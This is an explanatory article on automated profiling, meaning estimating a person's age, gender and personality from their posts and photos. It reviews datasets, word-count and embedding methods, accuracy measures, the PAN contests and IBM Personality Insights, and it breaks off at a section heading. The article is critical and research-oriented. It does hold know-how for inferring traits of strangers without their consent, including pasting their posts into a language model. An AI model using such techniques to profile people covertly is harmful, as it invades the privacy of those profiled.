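# Inferring personality, age and gender from text and photos, and the privacy risks

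## What does it mean to infer age, gender or personality from posts and photos?

Software can estimate a person's age, gender and personality from the text and pictures they put online, without asking them. Social media companies commonly build such profiles, as Wang, Poon and colleagues (2018) note in *VirtualIdentity*, usually to tailor advertisements and recommendations. Investigators can also use these methods, since the wording of an anonymous harassing message may narrow down what kind of person wrote it.

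Suppose someone posts, "Third night shift this week and the vending machine ate my coins again. Two hundred pages of Middlemarch left, so nobody spoil it!! Sorry to everyone I still owe a reply." Their profile picture shows one adult in a woollen hat on the deck of a ferry. The writer mentions working nights, having a novel to finish and owing people replies, but doesn't state their age, gender or personality. A program might still return "27 to 34, female, high openness, low extraversion", and each item would be an estimate based on patterns in other people's posts and faces.

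Posts and photos are user-generated content, meaning text, images and other material that people themselves post or send. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to estimate a person's characteristics, though data-protection law has a longer definition. Its central step is attribute inference, which means deducing a fact the person did not state, such as age or gender, from other data. Researchers who infer a writer's traits from text call their field author profiling.

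If the post had included "I'm 31", a program that picked out the number would have read the age rather than inferred it. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple models on comments from Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. Some of their best results came from forums about money, where people often describe their circumstances outright ("I'm a single male"), so some of that success probably came from people stating their traits. But forums about feminism, where one might expect gender to be obvious, gave weak results for gender, and some forums with no visible link to a trait gave strong results for it.

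### From known people to strangers

Wang and colleagues built VirtualIdentity, a system that predicts a person's age, gender and personality from a passage of text and a profile picture. It is a useful example of the whole pipeline because its parts are simple.

Researchers first need data from people whose traits they already know. For personality, Wang and colleagues used 2,467 essays by psychology students who had spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came to mind, and whose personality scores were on record. For age and gender, they started with 460,723 face images from the film site IMDB. They removed images with no face, several faces, no gender label or an impossible age, such as a negative number. That left 318,562 images, of which they used 6,000 for training. The trait value attached to each essay or face is the ground truth, the label that everyone who later uses the data treats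 as correct.

The software then converts the text or photo into features, measurable properties that go into a model as numbers. VirtualIdentity uses 43 features for text, including counts of emotion words, long words and punctuation marks. The night-shift post has 31 words, an average of 10.3 words per sentence, five words longer than six letters and two exclamation marks, so part of its feature list would be 31, 10.3, 5, 2. A face becomes 136 numbers that record the positions of the eyes, nose, mouth and other landmarks. Agarwalla and Sayer replaced hand-picked counts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words or passages, with similar numbers for those used in similar ways.

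Fitting the model means finding the weights that best separate the labelled people. VirtualIdentity uses support vector machines, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. With **x** for the features, **a** for the weights and *b* for the threshold, the model predicts that a person has the trait if ⟨**x**, **a**⟩ − *b* is positive and lacks it if the result is negative. Suppose, with invented weights, that a model for openness gives each long word 0.2 and each exclamation mark −0.1, and has a threshold of 0.5. The post's five long words and two exclamation marks add up to 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the model predicts "open". For age, VirtualIdentity uses three such models. The first predicts whether a person is under 35. If so, the second predicts whether they are under 27; if not, the third predicts whether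 they are over 43.

Before anyone relies on the weights, the builders should test them on labelled people left out of training, because a flexible model can memorise its examples and learn nothing useful. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 studies and found only 44 that explicitly kept training, tuning and testing data separate. Splitting the student essays can also go wrong, because the collection reportedly has at least two essays per student, and the same student may end up in both the training and test data.

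After training, the model is used on strangers. Its training data came from psychology students and from people with a page on a film site, and the night-shift worker may be neither. Novikov and colleagues found that text models do substantially worse on kinds of text they were not trained on, though still better than chance.

### Where the right answers come from

Age is the simplest target because people state it as a number. Many datasets then sort the numbers into brackets. PAN, a series of text analysis contests, did this in 2015 with Twitter users who had reported their own age. *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015* (Rangel, Celli and colleagues, 2015) lists the brackets as 18–24, 25–34, 35–49 and 50 or over. With these brackets, guessing that a 35-year-old is 34 is as wrong as guessing 20. The first contest avoided this problem by leaving gaps between its brackets,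 which were 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47 (PAN, *Author Profiling 2013*, 2013). Leaving out the ages in between makes the test cleaner, but also easier than guessing ages in real life.

Stated ages also become outdated. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Gjurković (2025) describes PANDORA, a collection of 17.6 million Reddit comments by 10,288 people. The age labels came from phrases such as "I am 18 years old" and from the short tags users put beside their names. When a user's tags had given several ages over time, Gjurković kept the latest, so an old comment may be labelled with an age its writer had not yet reached.

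Gender is usually recorded as a declared label with two possible values. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, examined how earlier studies got their labels. Several copied the setting in a blog profile without reporting which options the site offered. One matched first names on Twitter against US census data. In another, the researchers read each blog and assigned a gender themselves, partly from language they considered typical of one gender. Another found about 1,000 Twitter users by starting from sororities, fraternities and male and female hygiene products. Larson objects that this last method is close to circular, since it assigns gender from what people write and follow and then predicts it from what they write.

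Whoever labels a photo sees only how the person looks, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a project to label the people in a very large collection of web images, records *perceived* gender. It uses only two values, on the grounds that visual cues do not reveal a non-binary identity and that automatic labelling handles such cases badly, and it acknowledges that this choice helps to erase non-binary people from datasets. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) covered 304 papers and found that most also treat gender as binary. A model that has learned only two labels misclassifies every non-binary person, and its published accuracy does not reflect these errors because the test data use the same two labels.

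Personality is harder to define than age or gender. Most psychologists describe it with the Big Five, a model that grew out of the idea that people develop words for the important differences between them. Researchers asked people to pick the adjectives that described them, looked at which adjectives they tended to pick together, and repeatedly found five broad groups. Each person has a score on all five, and most people score near the middle.

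Researchers get the scores from a self-report, the person's own answers to a questionnaire. One free questionnaire, from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), has 50 short statements, ten for each trait. People rate each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Agreeing raises the score | Agreeing lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, keen on new experiences | "Have a vivid imagination" | "Am not interested in abstract ideas" |
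| Conscientiousness | organised and reliable | "Am always prepared" | "Shirk my duties" |
| Extraversion | outgoing and sociable | "Am the life of the party" | "Don't talk a lot" |
| Agreeableness | cooperative and considerate | "Sympathize with others' feelings" | "Insult people" |
| Neuroticism | prone to worry and distress | "Get stressed out easily" | "Am relaxed most of the time" |

IPIP scores neuroticism in reverse, as "Emotional Stability", and calls openness "Intellect/Imagination". The score for each trait is the sum of the answers, after flipping the answers to statements that describe the opposite of the trait, so that a 2 becomes a 4. Extraversion has five statements that describe an extravert and five that describe the opposite. Someone who answers 4 to all of the first group and 2 to all of the second gets 20 + 20 = 40, out of a possible 50.

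The summed score is a rough measurement. Novikov and colleagues report that when people retake the same questionnaire some weeks later, the two sets of scores correlate at between 0.67 and 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores from two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9. People also adjust their answers towards what sounds good, and they judge themselves by different standards. Gjurković gives the example of one person who thinks a social event a month is sociable and another who thinks of daily company. The IPIP instructions ask people to compare themselves with others of the same sex and roughly the same age, so a student and a pensioner with equal scores may behave quite differently.

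Datasets add further noise. PAN 2015 used a questionnaire of only ten statements, two per trait. For PANDORA, Gjurković found 1,608 people who had posted Big Five results on Reddit. The results came from a dozen tests and appeared as raw scores, percentiles or words like "average", so Gjurković had to convert them all to one scale. Some came from services that guess personality from text, including IBM's. Gjurković sensibly left those out, since a model trained on them would learn to imitate another model.

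Many datasets use the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead of Big Five scores. The MBTI sorts people into 16 types and is far more popular with the public than with academic psychologists. PANDORA has MBTI labels for 9,084 people. In other datasets, the labels are strangers' impressions. For one widely used set, paid raters judged 10,000 video clips of about 15 seconds each. A model trained on that set predicts how a person comes across, and Novikov and colleagues point out that strangers tend to agree with one another much more than with the person's own answers.

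### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If a program gets the gender of seven out of ten writers right, its accuracy is 0.7, or 70%. Whether that is good depends on the baseline, which is the score of a trivial method such as always giving the most common answer. If seven of the ten writers are women, a program that ignores the text and labels every writer a woman also scores 70%.

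A low accuracy can be respectable if the baseline is much lower. The best English entry in PAN's 2013 contest had an accuracy of 0.3894, against a baseline of 0.1650. Entries had to get both the age bracket and the gender right, which made six possible combinations. Two of the 21 teams scored below the baseline. In VirtualIdentity, the model that predicts gender from a face reached 0.738 against a baseline of 0.501. The model for extraversion reached only 0.512 against 0.500, about twelve extra correct answers per thousand people. Openness had the best result of the five personality traits, at 0.581 against 0.503.

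Agarwalla and Sayer report how much their models improve on a naive guess, using F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. The average gain is 0.25 for gender, 0.24 for whether someone is under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for the four MBTI dimensions. These averages cover only the combinations of forum and trait that had looked promising in earlier runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

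Targets on a scale, such as age in years or a trait score, require different measures. Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and true values. Correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the two move together. If three people are 20, 30 and 40 years old and a program predicts 30, 40 and 50, the mean absolute error is 10 years, which is poor, but the correlation is a perfect 1 because the order and spacing are right. Both figures are therefore useful. Rangel and colleagues cite work on Dutch Twitter users that reached correlations of up to 0.74 for age, with mean absolute errors between 4.1 and 6.8 years. In the personality studies that Novikov and colleagues reviewed, squared error, a similar measure that gives large misses extra weight, was more common than mean absolute error.

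Personality predictions are less accurate. Novikov and colleagues put the credible upper limit at a correlation of 0.42 to 0.48 with self-reports, depending on the trait. If five people have true extraversion scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a program predicts 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5, the correlation is exactly 0.4, even though the least extraverted person gets the second-highest prediction. Predictions that are useful for comparing groups can therefore be badly wrong for one person.

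Mean absolute error can be misleading because most people score near the middle on personality, so a program that always guesses the middle is rarely far off. If three true scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, answering 0.5 every time gives an average error of about 0.07. A contest on the video clips subtracted such errors from 1 and called the result "mean accuracy". The program in this example would score 0.93 on that measure. Novikov and colleagues found reviews that had confused mean accuracy with ordinary accuracy.

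### History

Counting words to learn about a writer is older than the web. In 1963 statisticians used this method to settle whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written the disputed Federalist Papers, and by the 1990s psychologists were collecting student essays to relate word use to personality. Novikov and colleagues date the first attempt to read psychological traits from digital traces to 2005. PAN began its author profiling contests in 2013 with age and gender, and added personality in 2015. Through social media, researchers could study tens of thousands of people. One study that Rangel and colleagues describe used the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers who had also taken a Big Five test. Much of that research relied on myPersonality, a Facebook app whose operators stopped sharing its data with other academics in 2018. Companies also turned the method into products such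 as IBM's Personality Insights, which let customers submit someone's tweets and get back a set of trait scores. Large language models (LLMs), general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of text, have since removed most of the labour, because anyone can now paste in a stranger's posts and ask for an estimate in plain language.

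## How does a program estimate these traits from writing?

The earliest programs counted words from lists compiled by hand. The best known is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which social psychologists started in the early 1990s to count positive and negative emotion words. It soon grew to about 80 categories, including articles, pronouns, family, work and religion. *Language modeling for personality prediction* (Cutler, 2021) describes how two to six judges each listed words that seemed to fit a category, then brainstormed more as a group. The 2015 version covers about 6,400 words, word stems and emoticons, many of which belong to several categories. "Cried", for example, counts as sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, a verb and a focus on the past.

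A person's score for a category is the share of their words that belong to it. If someone writes 1,000 words and 60 of them are "I", "me" or "my", their score for first-person singular pronouns is 6%. Researchers call this a closed-vocabulary approach, because the program ignores any word that isn't on a list.

In 1999 the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King compared the LIWC scores of essays by more than 1,200 students with the students' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. According to the summary in *Using Nuances of Emotion to Identify Personality* (2013), more neurotic students used more negative emotion words and more first-person pronouns, and more agreeable students used more positive emotion words. The essays are part of the collection that VirtualIdentity later used.

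Such links exist but are weak. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) pooled 31 samples totaling 85,724 people. Each trait's strongest correlation with any single LIWC category was between 0.08 and 0.14. All 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the variance in self-reported personality, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23, but 38.5% of the variance in other people's ratings of the writer's personality. Word counts therefore seem to predict how others see a writer much better than how writers describe themselves.

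### From word counts to an estimate

Suppose someone posts, "I start my new job Monday and I can't sleep. The flat is full of boxes and the cat sulks." A program uses four features to decide whether the writer is 23 or older. The weights below are invented, but their signs follow research findings that older people use more articles and say "I" less, and that posts shift from school to work as people age.

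| Feature | Count | Share of the 20 words | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles ("the") | 2 | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| "I", "me", "my" | 3 | 15% | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Work words ("job") | 1 | 5% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| School words | 0 | 0% | −0.20 | 0.00 |

The products add up to 1.25. If the threshold is 1, the sum is 0.25 above it and the program outputs "23 or older". VirtualIdentity uses the same rule, with the shares as **x**. The rule can be written as sign(**x**·**a** − *b*), where "sign" means that only the plus or minus matters. It needs only multiplication, addition and one comparison, so it is also practical to compute in secret, as a later section explains.

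To estimate an age in years, the program can use regression, which takes the weighted sum as the estimate instead of comparing it with a threshold. With a starting value of 20 and weights of 0.4, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.8, the estimate is 20 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 25.

Changing "job" to "term" leaves the post with one school word and no work words, so the first sum falls from 1.25 to −0.75 and the answer changes to "under 23". The regression estimate drops from 25 to 17. One word has this much effect because it makes up 5% of the text. In a text of 4,000 words it would make up 0.025%, and the estimate would barely move. This is why many of the studies below use everything a person has posted.

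One of the simplest ways to train the program is to go through the labelled examples one by one and change the weights whenever its answer is wrong. Suppose the writer of the original post is really 19. The program then subtracts a small fraction of each share, say 0.001 of it, from the matching weight. The weight for articles falls from 0.10 to 0.09, the one for "I" words from −0.05 to −0.065, and the one for work words from 0.20 to 0.195. The sum is now 0.9 − 0.975 + 0.975 = 0.9, just below the threshold, so the answer is correct. A single post shouldn't have this much influence, but over thousands of examples the accidental changes tend to cancel out and the consistent ones add up.

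Most of the studies in this section used methods that consider all the examples at once. Ridge regression, for instance, looks for the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (true value − predicted value)² + λ Σ (weight)²

The first part adds up the squared errors over all the people in the training data. The second part penalises large weights. Without this penalty, a model with thousands of features could put a huge weight on a rare word that happened to appear in the posts of two very extraverted people. λ sets how strong the penalty is, and researchers choose it by testing several values on data from people held back from training.

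### Style and subject in 19,320 blogs

Studies of age and gender have been larger than studies of personality, because bloggers often list their age and gender in their profiles. In 2006 Jonathan Schler, Moshe Koppel, Shlomo Argamon and James Pennebaker published a study of how age and gender affect blogging. Bar-Ilan University shares the blogs they collected with other researchers as *The Blog Authorship Corpus*. It has 8,240 blogs by people aged 13–17, 8,086 by people aged 23–27 and 2,994 by people aged 33–47, with equal numbers of male and female bloggers in each group.

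The same four researchers, including Argamon and Koppel, then asked how much of the signal comes from what people write about and how much from how they write. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, they trained one model on style, one on content and one on both. The style features were the frequencies of function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, and of grammatical groups of these words. The content features were the 1,000 fairly common words that best separated the groups. The program learned a separate list of weights for each possible answer and chose the answer with the highest weighted sum. The blogs averaged 7,250 words per author. For two further traits, the researchers used English essays by foreign students and the Texas student essays.

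| Accuracy (%) | Baseline | Style | Content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
| Native language (5 groups) | 20.0 | 65.1 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Neuroticism (high or low) | 50.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

The content words that best predicted age followed the stages of life. Teenagers wrote "school", "bored" and "haha", people in their twenties wrote "apartment", "office" and "bar", and the oldest group wrote "husband", "wife" and "daughter". Style mostly separated teenagers from the two adult groups, largely because teenagers left out apostrophes ("im", "dont"). The two adult groups had the same strongest style features. The style cues that best predicted gender were pronouns for women, and articles and prepositions for men. The best content words were "love", "boyfriend" and "mom" for women, and "software",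 "system" and "game" for men.

Age and gender cues also overlap. In *Mining the Blogosphere*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues analysed over 140 million words of blog text and found that the main difference, both between men and women and between older and younger writers, was whether they wrote about the outside world or their inner lives. Language more typical of men also becomes more common with age. A text with many articles ("the", "a") might come from a man or an older woman, so a program that ignores age will sometimes mistake one for the other.

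For neuroticism, style predicted better than content, which was close to chance. Argamon and colleagues think the few useful content words, about worries at one end of the trait and relaxing at the other, got lost among hundreds of irrelevant ones. When they used only the ten most informative content words, accuracy rose to 68.2%. But they had only 198 essays, so each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. They also excluded the middle third of the students, who were neither high nor low in neuroticism. That makes the task easier than in real life, where a program would have to know in advance who belongs in the middle to leave them out.

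### Letting the data choose the words

A word list written in advance can miss useful words. In a study of 406 bloggers, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni found that agreeable people write "hug" more often, but LIWC has no category for physical affection. An open-vocabulary approach instead checks which words in the texts correlate with each trait.

In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues estimated these traits from the Facebook status updates of 74,859 volunteers from the myPersonality app. Each had written at least 1,000 words, with an average of 4,129 words over 206 updates, and nearly all had completed a Big Five personality questionnaire. Their average age was 23, and 62% were women.

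The program first collected every word and every phrase of two or three words. It kept a phrase only if its words occurred together much more often than chance would predict. For "sick of", this means comparing the frequency of the phrase with the frequency of "sick" multiplied by the frequency of "of". The researchers then removed anything that fewer than 1% of the volunteers had used, which left 24,530 words and phrases.

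The program also sorted words into 2,000 topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, which assumes that each message mixes a few topics and that certain words are more likely in each topic. The method then searches for topics that would make the observed messages likely. It is given no word meanings, so it grouped the days of the week only because people use them in similar messages. To score a person on a topic, the program multiplies how often they use each word by how strongly that word indicates the topic, then adds up the results.

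If researchers test 20,000 words against a trait, many will appear linked to it by chance. Schwartz and colleagues therefore divided their usual cut-off for statistical significance, 0.001, by the number of features tested. Using a less strict test, they also checked how many people such a search needs. They found no words or phrases that reliably differed by gender with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000, and 13,152 with 50,000. Most earlier studies were too small for this kind of search, which is one reason they relied on categories.

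To compare the two approaches, the researchers trained models on data from three quarters of the volunteers and tested them on the rest. They used a linear support vector machine for gender and ridge regression for everything else.

| Trait | Measure | LIWC | Words, phrases and topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | accuracy | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| Age | correlation | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Openness | correlation | 0.29 | 0.42 |
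| Extraversion | correlation | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | correlation | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | correlation | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Neuroticism | correlation | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Labelling everyone a woman would have been right about 62% of the time. Adding LIWC's hand-made word lists to the open-vocabulary features didn't improve any of the results. Schwartz and colleagues still recommend such lists for small samples and for testing a specific theory, and the lists also make it easier to compare studies.

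Many of the words fit common ideas about the traits. Extraverts wrote "party" and "love you", while introverts wrote "computer", "reading" and "anime". Neurotic people wrote "sick of" and "depressed", and emotionally stable people wrote about sports, holidays and church. People low in openness used more abbreviations such as "ur" and "2day". As people got older, their posts moved from school to college to work to family. Words about drinking also changed with age, with "hangover" and "wasted" typical of ages 19 to 22 and "beer" and "ale" typical of 23 to 29.

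Some cues were harder to predict. For example, men put "my" before "wife" and "girlfriend" much more consistently than women put it before "husband" and "boyfriend". Women used a wider range of words there, including "her" and "amazing", partly because they talked more about other people's partners.

### The PAN contests

Results from different datasets are hard to compare, which is why the PAN contests gave all teams the same texts. In the 2015 contest, teams had to profile Twitter users in English, Spanish, Italian and Dutch. For each user, a program returned a gender, an age bracket and five personality scores between −0.5 and +0.5. PAN's *Author Profiling 2015* (2015) gives the formula for the overall ranking:

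((1 − RMSE) + joint accuracy) / 2

RMSE, the root mean square error, measures the typical gap between predicted and true personality scores. Joint accuracy is the share of users for whom the program predicts both age bracket and gender correctly. Like the "mean accuracy" used for the video clips, this formula rewards guessing the middle. A program that predicts 0 for everyone gets at least 0.5 for the personality half, because none of its errors can be larger than 0.5.

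The contests also showed that accuracy depends on the kind of text. In the early years, entries got both age and gender right for around 40% of Twitter users, but for only about 25% of people who had written hotel reviews. People reviewing a hotel have less reason to mention school, work or family.

### From words to embeddings

A program that counts words treats "homework" and "coursework" as unrelated. If "coursework" never appears in the training data, the program learns nothing about it. Word embeddings solve this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers. A program goes through a large amount of text and adjusts these numbers until they help it predict which words appear nearby, so words used in similar ways end up with similar numbers.

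Suppose, with invented numbers, that "homework" is represented as (0.9, 0.1), "coursework" as (0.8, 0.2) and "mortgage" as (0.1, 0.9). A model trained on posts about homework and mortgages might learn the weights (−1, 1), where a higher weighted sum indicates an older writer. "Homework" then scores −0.8 and "mortgage" scores 0.8. "Coursework" scores −0.6, so it counts as a sign of youth even though no labelled post contained the word.

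Early systems represented a whole text by averaging the embeddings of its words, then gave the average to a linear model. One team in PAN's 2016 contest used this method and correctly identified the gender of 68.2% of English writers and the age bracket of 44.8%. IBM's Personality Insights also combined word embeddings with regression, as the next section describes. But averaging ignores word order, so "I hate my job, not my boss" and "I hate my boss, not my job" have the same average, although they might suggest different things about the writer.

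Later models turned whole sentences into numbers and took word order into account. Cutler compared LIWC, plain word counts and RoBERTa, a neural network trained on a large amount of text, on the same Facebook updates. LIWC explained almost none of the variance in many traits. Word counts did well when there was data from many people whose traits were known, but RoBERTa did far better on personality traits when there were few such people. The share of variance explained rose from 0.03 to 0.25 for impulsiveness and from 0.03 to 0.19 for satisfaction with life. Cutler had first trained the network to predict answers to 100 Big Five questions, so it needed data from only a few hundred people to learn a related trait.

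In their 2026 study of Reddit, Agarwalla and Sayer also used embeddings of whole comments, with more than a million comments in the final stage. They predicted traits from these embeddings with logistic regression or a decision tree. Logistic regression is another linear method, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers in the embedding.

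Their improvements over a naive guess look larger than they are. When two groups are equal in size, always giving the same answer has an F1 score of only about 0.33, because it never finds anyone in the second group. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5. On balanced data, the average gain of 0.25 for gender means a modest F1 of about 0.58. The best result, for whether people in a forum about bipolar disorder were under 25, would be about 0.78. The worst, for the "thinking" trait in a forum for transgender men, would be about 0.35, which is worse than tossing a coin.

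Agarwalla and Sayer don't say whether they kept each writer's comments together when they divided the data, so the model may sometimes have recognised a person's habits rather than a trait, as with the student essays. Even so, it's notable that such a simple method finds anything in text as short as a single comment.

The results also depended on how people write in each forum. Introversion was hard to predict in a forum for teenagers, where comments are short and full of slang and jokes, and easier in a forum about Donald Trump, where people argue at length. Results were relatively poor in a forum devoted to one Myers-Briggs type. Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that people there discuss personality in general terms without revealing much of their own.

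### Why personality is harder than age or gender

Every method, from closed lists to embeddings, has predicted personality less well than age and gender. Noise in the personality labels explains only a small part of the gap. *The kernel of truth* and the Facebook study both relied on questionnaires, which are noisier than a stated age. When people retake a questionnaire, their scores correlate at 0.67 at the low end of the range that Novikov and colleagues report. With that value, a standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of 0.67, which would raise the Facebook result for openness from 0.42 to about 0.51, still far below the 0.84 for age.

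Age is probably easier to infer than personality because it shapes what happens to people. Most people of 15 go to school and most people of 40 don't, so the subject of a post narrows down the writer's age even if they never think about it. Gender affects many small, frequent choices, and people often mention a husband or wife, which is a clue to their own gender. No comparable event happens to all introverts. Extraversion is a general tendency across many situations, and most people are near the middle, so an introvert may well post about a party and an extravert about a book. Schwartz and colleagues note that their best personality result was slightly above what psychologists had considered the upper limit for predicting personality from behaviour.

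Some researchers use more than the words themselves. Karanatsiou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2020) recruited 243 Twitter users, collected 350,000 of their tweets, and combined language with measures of emotion and online behaviour. Their model also used the relationships between traits, so an estimate of one helped it estimate another. On their data, the root mean square error for personality was 0.203, which is 29% lower than the 0.284 of an earlier method, though 243 people is a small group for a model with so many features.

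The amount of text also matters. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that the links between LIWC categories and personality were mostly stronger in longer texts. *Can personality traits be measured by analyzing written language* (2021) reports average correlations between 0.26 and 0.30 across all the methods it reviewed. Estimating gender takes less text. Rangel and colleagues cite work that reached 72.1% accuracy on short segments of blog posts.

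### Profiling the person who receives a message

People adapt their language to whoever they are talking to, so a message may also contain clues about its recipient. In *Recipient Profiling*, Bórquez, Keller and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program can predict a recipient's gender from what others say to them. They trained three language models on transcripts of phone calls, dialogue from films and reporters' questions to tennis players. No recipient appeared in both the training and test data. Random guessing would score 50%.

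| What the program read | Average length | Accuracy for the recipient's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 927 characters | 75–77% |
| Questions to tennis players | 103 characters | about 68% |
| Film dialogue | 53 characters | about 60% |

The longest texts gave the best results, although Bórquez and colleagues didn't test the effect of length separately. They also didn't check how often the programs relied on obvious clues such as "sir" or "madam". In the tennis interviews, part of the signal may come from the reporters' bias, since an earlier study of the same interviews found that reporters asked men more questions about the game. Film dialogue has a similar problem, because screenwriters decide how characters talk to women and men.

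These experiments covered only gender, and the phone-call test set had just 70 recipients. But they suggest that even someone who never writes in public may be profiled from the messages that friends and colleagues send them.

### Why the cues stop working elsewhere

A model can score well for reasons unrelated to the trait. In the experiment on foreign students' essays, a model using content words identified the writer's native language 82.3% of the time. For Spanish speakers, the most useful words included "restoration", "comedy" and "Hardcastle", the name of a family in an eighteenth-century English play. The students hadn't chosen their own topics, and Argamon and colleagues conclude that the differences in content most likely came from the assignments. Most of these clues would be missing from posts about football.

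Words also change meaning from one setting to another. "Crude" is usually negative in a student essay, but in a report from an energy company it probably describes oil. The link between gender and emoticon use can also depend on the sample. A study of 100 teenage bloggers found that boys used more emoticons than girls, while several larger studies found that women used more than men.

When Bórquez and colleagues tested each recipient model on a dataset it hadn't trained on, accuracy fell to between 51% and 58%. PAN made this kind of test the subject of its 2016 contest. Teams trained their programs on tweets and then had to profile people from another kind of social media text, without knowing which kind. The winning team used simpler cues that weren't specific to one language, such as punctuation, capital letters and word length. Its joint accuracy for age and gender, combined across English,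 Spanish and Dutch, was 0.53.

Translation doesn't solve the problem for languages with little training data. A team from Xerox tried it for the 2015 contest, and *XRCE Personal Language Analytics Engine for Multilingual Author Profiling* (2015) reports that the signals of age and gender seemed to disappear in machine translation. Grammar is one reason this can happen. A Spanish-speaking woman writes "estoy cansada" and a man writes "estoy cansado", but both become "I'm tired" in English.

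A model's age estimates can also become outdated. Schwartz and colleagues collected updates from January 2009 to October 2011, too short a period to show whether people use a word because they are young or because they were born in a certain decade. People will drop the word as they grow up if the cause is age, but keep it if the cause is their generation. A blogger who was 15 in 2006 is 35 in 2026 and may still write "haha", while many phones now put back the apostrophes that teenagers used to leave out. A model trained on the old blogs could classify the 35-year-old as a teenager and a real teenager as an adult.

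## How did IBM Personality Insights work, and how well did it measure personality?

IBM announced Personality Insights, an online service that estimated personality from writing, in February 2015, according to BBVA API Market's *IBM Watson Personality Insights, or how developers can create ‘psychologist apps’* (2015). The service was part of Watson, IBM's family of AI products. Developers and businesses could connect their own software to it, so it could profile people who had never dealt with IBM.

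The first version of Personality Insights relied on word lists. IBM's researchers loaded Watson with personality dictionaries that scientists had already compiled, according to a 2015 radio story from Michigan Public. *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2019) reports that these included parts of LIWC. IBM later switched to word embeddings, using a method its researchers Arnoux, Xu and colleagues described in *25 Tweets to Know You* (2017).

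### One request, step by step

Suppose a company wants a profile of someone who has posted 80 tweets, or about 1,200 words. Its software sends the text to IBM and can also send the time of each tweet. The text can be in English, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese or Korean.

In the published method, the program first strips web addresses, hashtags, numbers and punctuation from the text and changes capitals to lowercase, so "So EXCITED for Friday!!! #weekend" becomes "so excited for friday". This removes some of the cues that other programs use, such as exclamation marks.

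The program then looks up each word in GloVe ("global vectors"), a ready-made set of word embeddings. Arnoux and colleagues used a version that gives each word 200 numbers, learned from two billion tweets. GloVe starts by counting how often each pair of words appears close together. It then looks for numbers that fit the counts:

**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the count for words i and j, **w**ᵢ and **w**ⱼ are their lists of numbers, and bᵢ and bⱼ adjust for some words being common everywhere. The program averages the lists for all the words in the 80 tweets to get 200 numbers that represent the person.

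A separate model for each trait turns these 200 numbers into a score. The models use Gaussian process regression, which estimates a person's score by starting from the average in the training data and moving towards the scores of the people whose writing is most similar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data has only two people, who write nothing like each other. Their extraversion scores are 0.74 and 0.34, which are 0.20 above and 0.20 below the average of 0.54. The new writer has a similarity of 0.8 to the first person and 0.2 to the second, so the model computes 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12. If it treats half of the variation in scores as noise, it halves this to 0.06 and adds it to the average, predicting 0.60. A writer who resembled neither person would get the average, 0.54.

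With more people, the formula is:

prediction = m + **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹(**y** − m)

The known scores are **y**, and their average is m. The new writer's similarities to the known people are in **k**, and the known people's similarities to one another are in **K**. Including **K** keeps ten people who write almost identically from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence. The amount of noise is σ², and the identity matrix **I** is used to add it to each person's own entry in **K**.

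The company gets back a profile with several parts:

| Part | Contents | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five | five traits, each with six narrower "facets" | percentile, with a raw score on request |
| Needs | twelve scores for what the person may want from a product | same |
| Values | five scores for what may motivate their decisions | same |
| Consumption preferences | likely tastes and habits | 0 (unlikely), 0.5 (neutral) or 1 (likely) |
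| Behaviour | how posts are spread over the day and week, if the company sent the times | percentages |

The consumption preferences could be very specific. In one sample profile, *Mark Zuckerberg personality insights*, the service rated Zuckerberg as likely to enjoy war films and classical music, and unlikely to enjoy drama films or rap.

### Percentiles, raw scores and the amount of text

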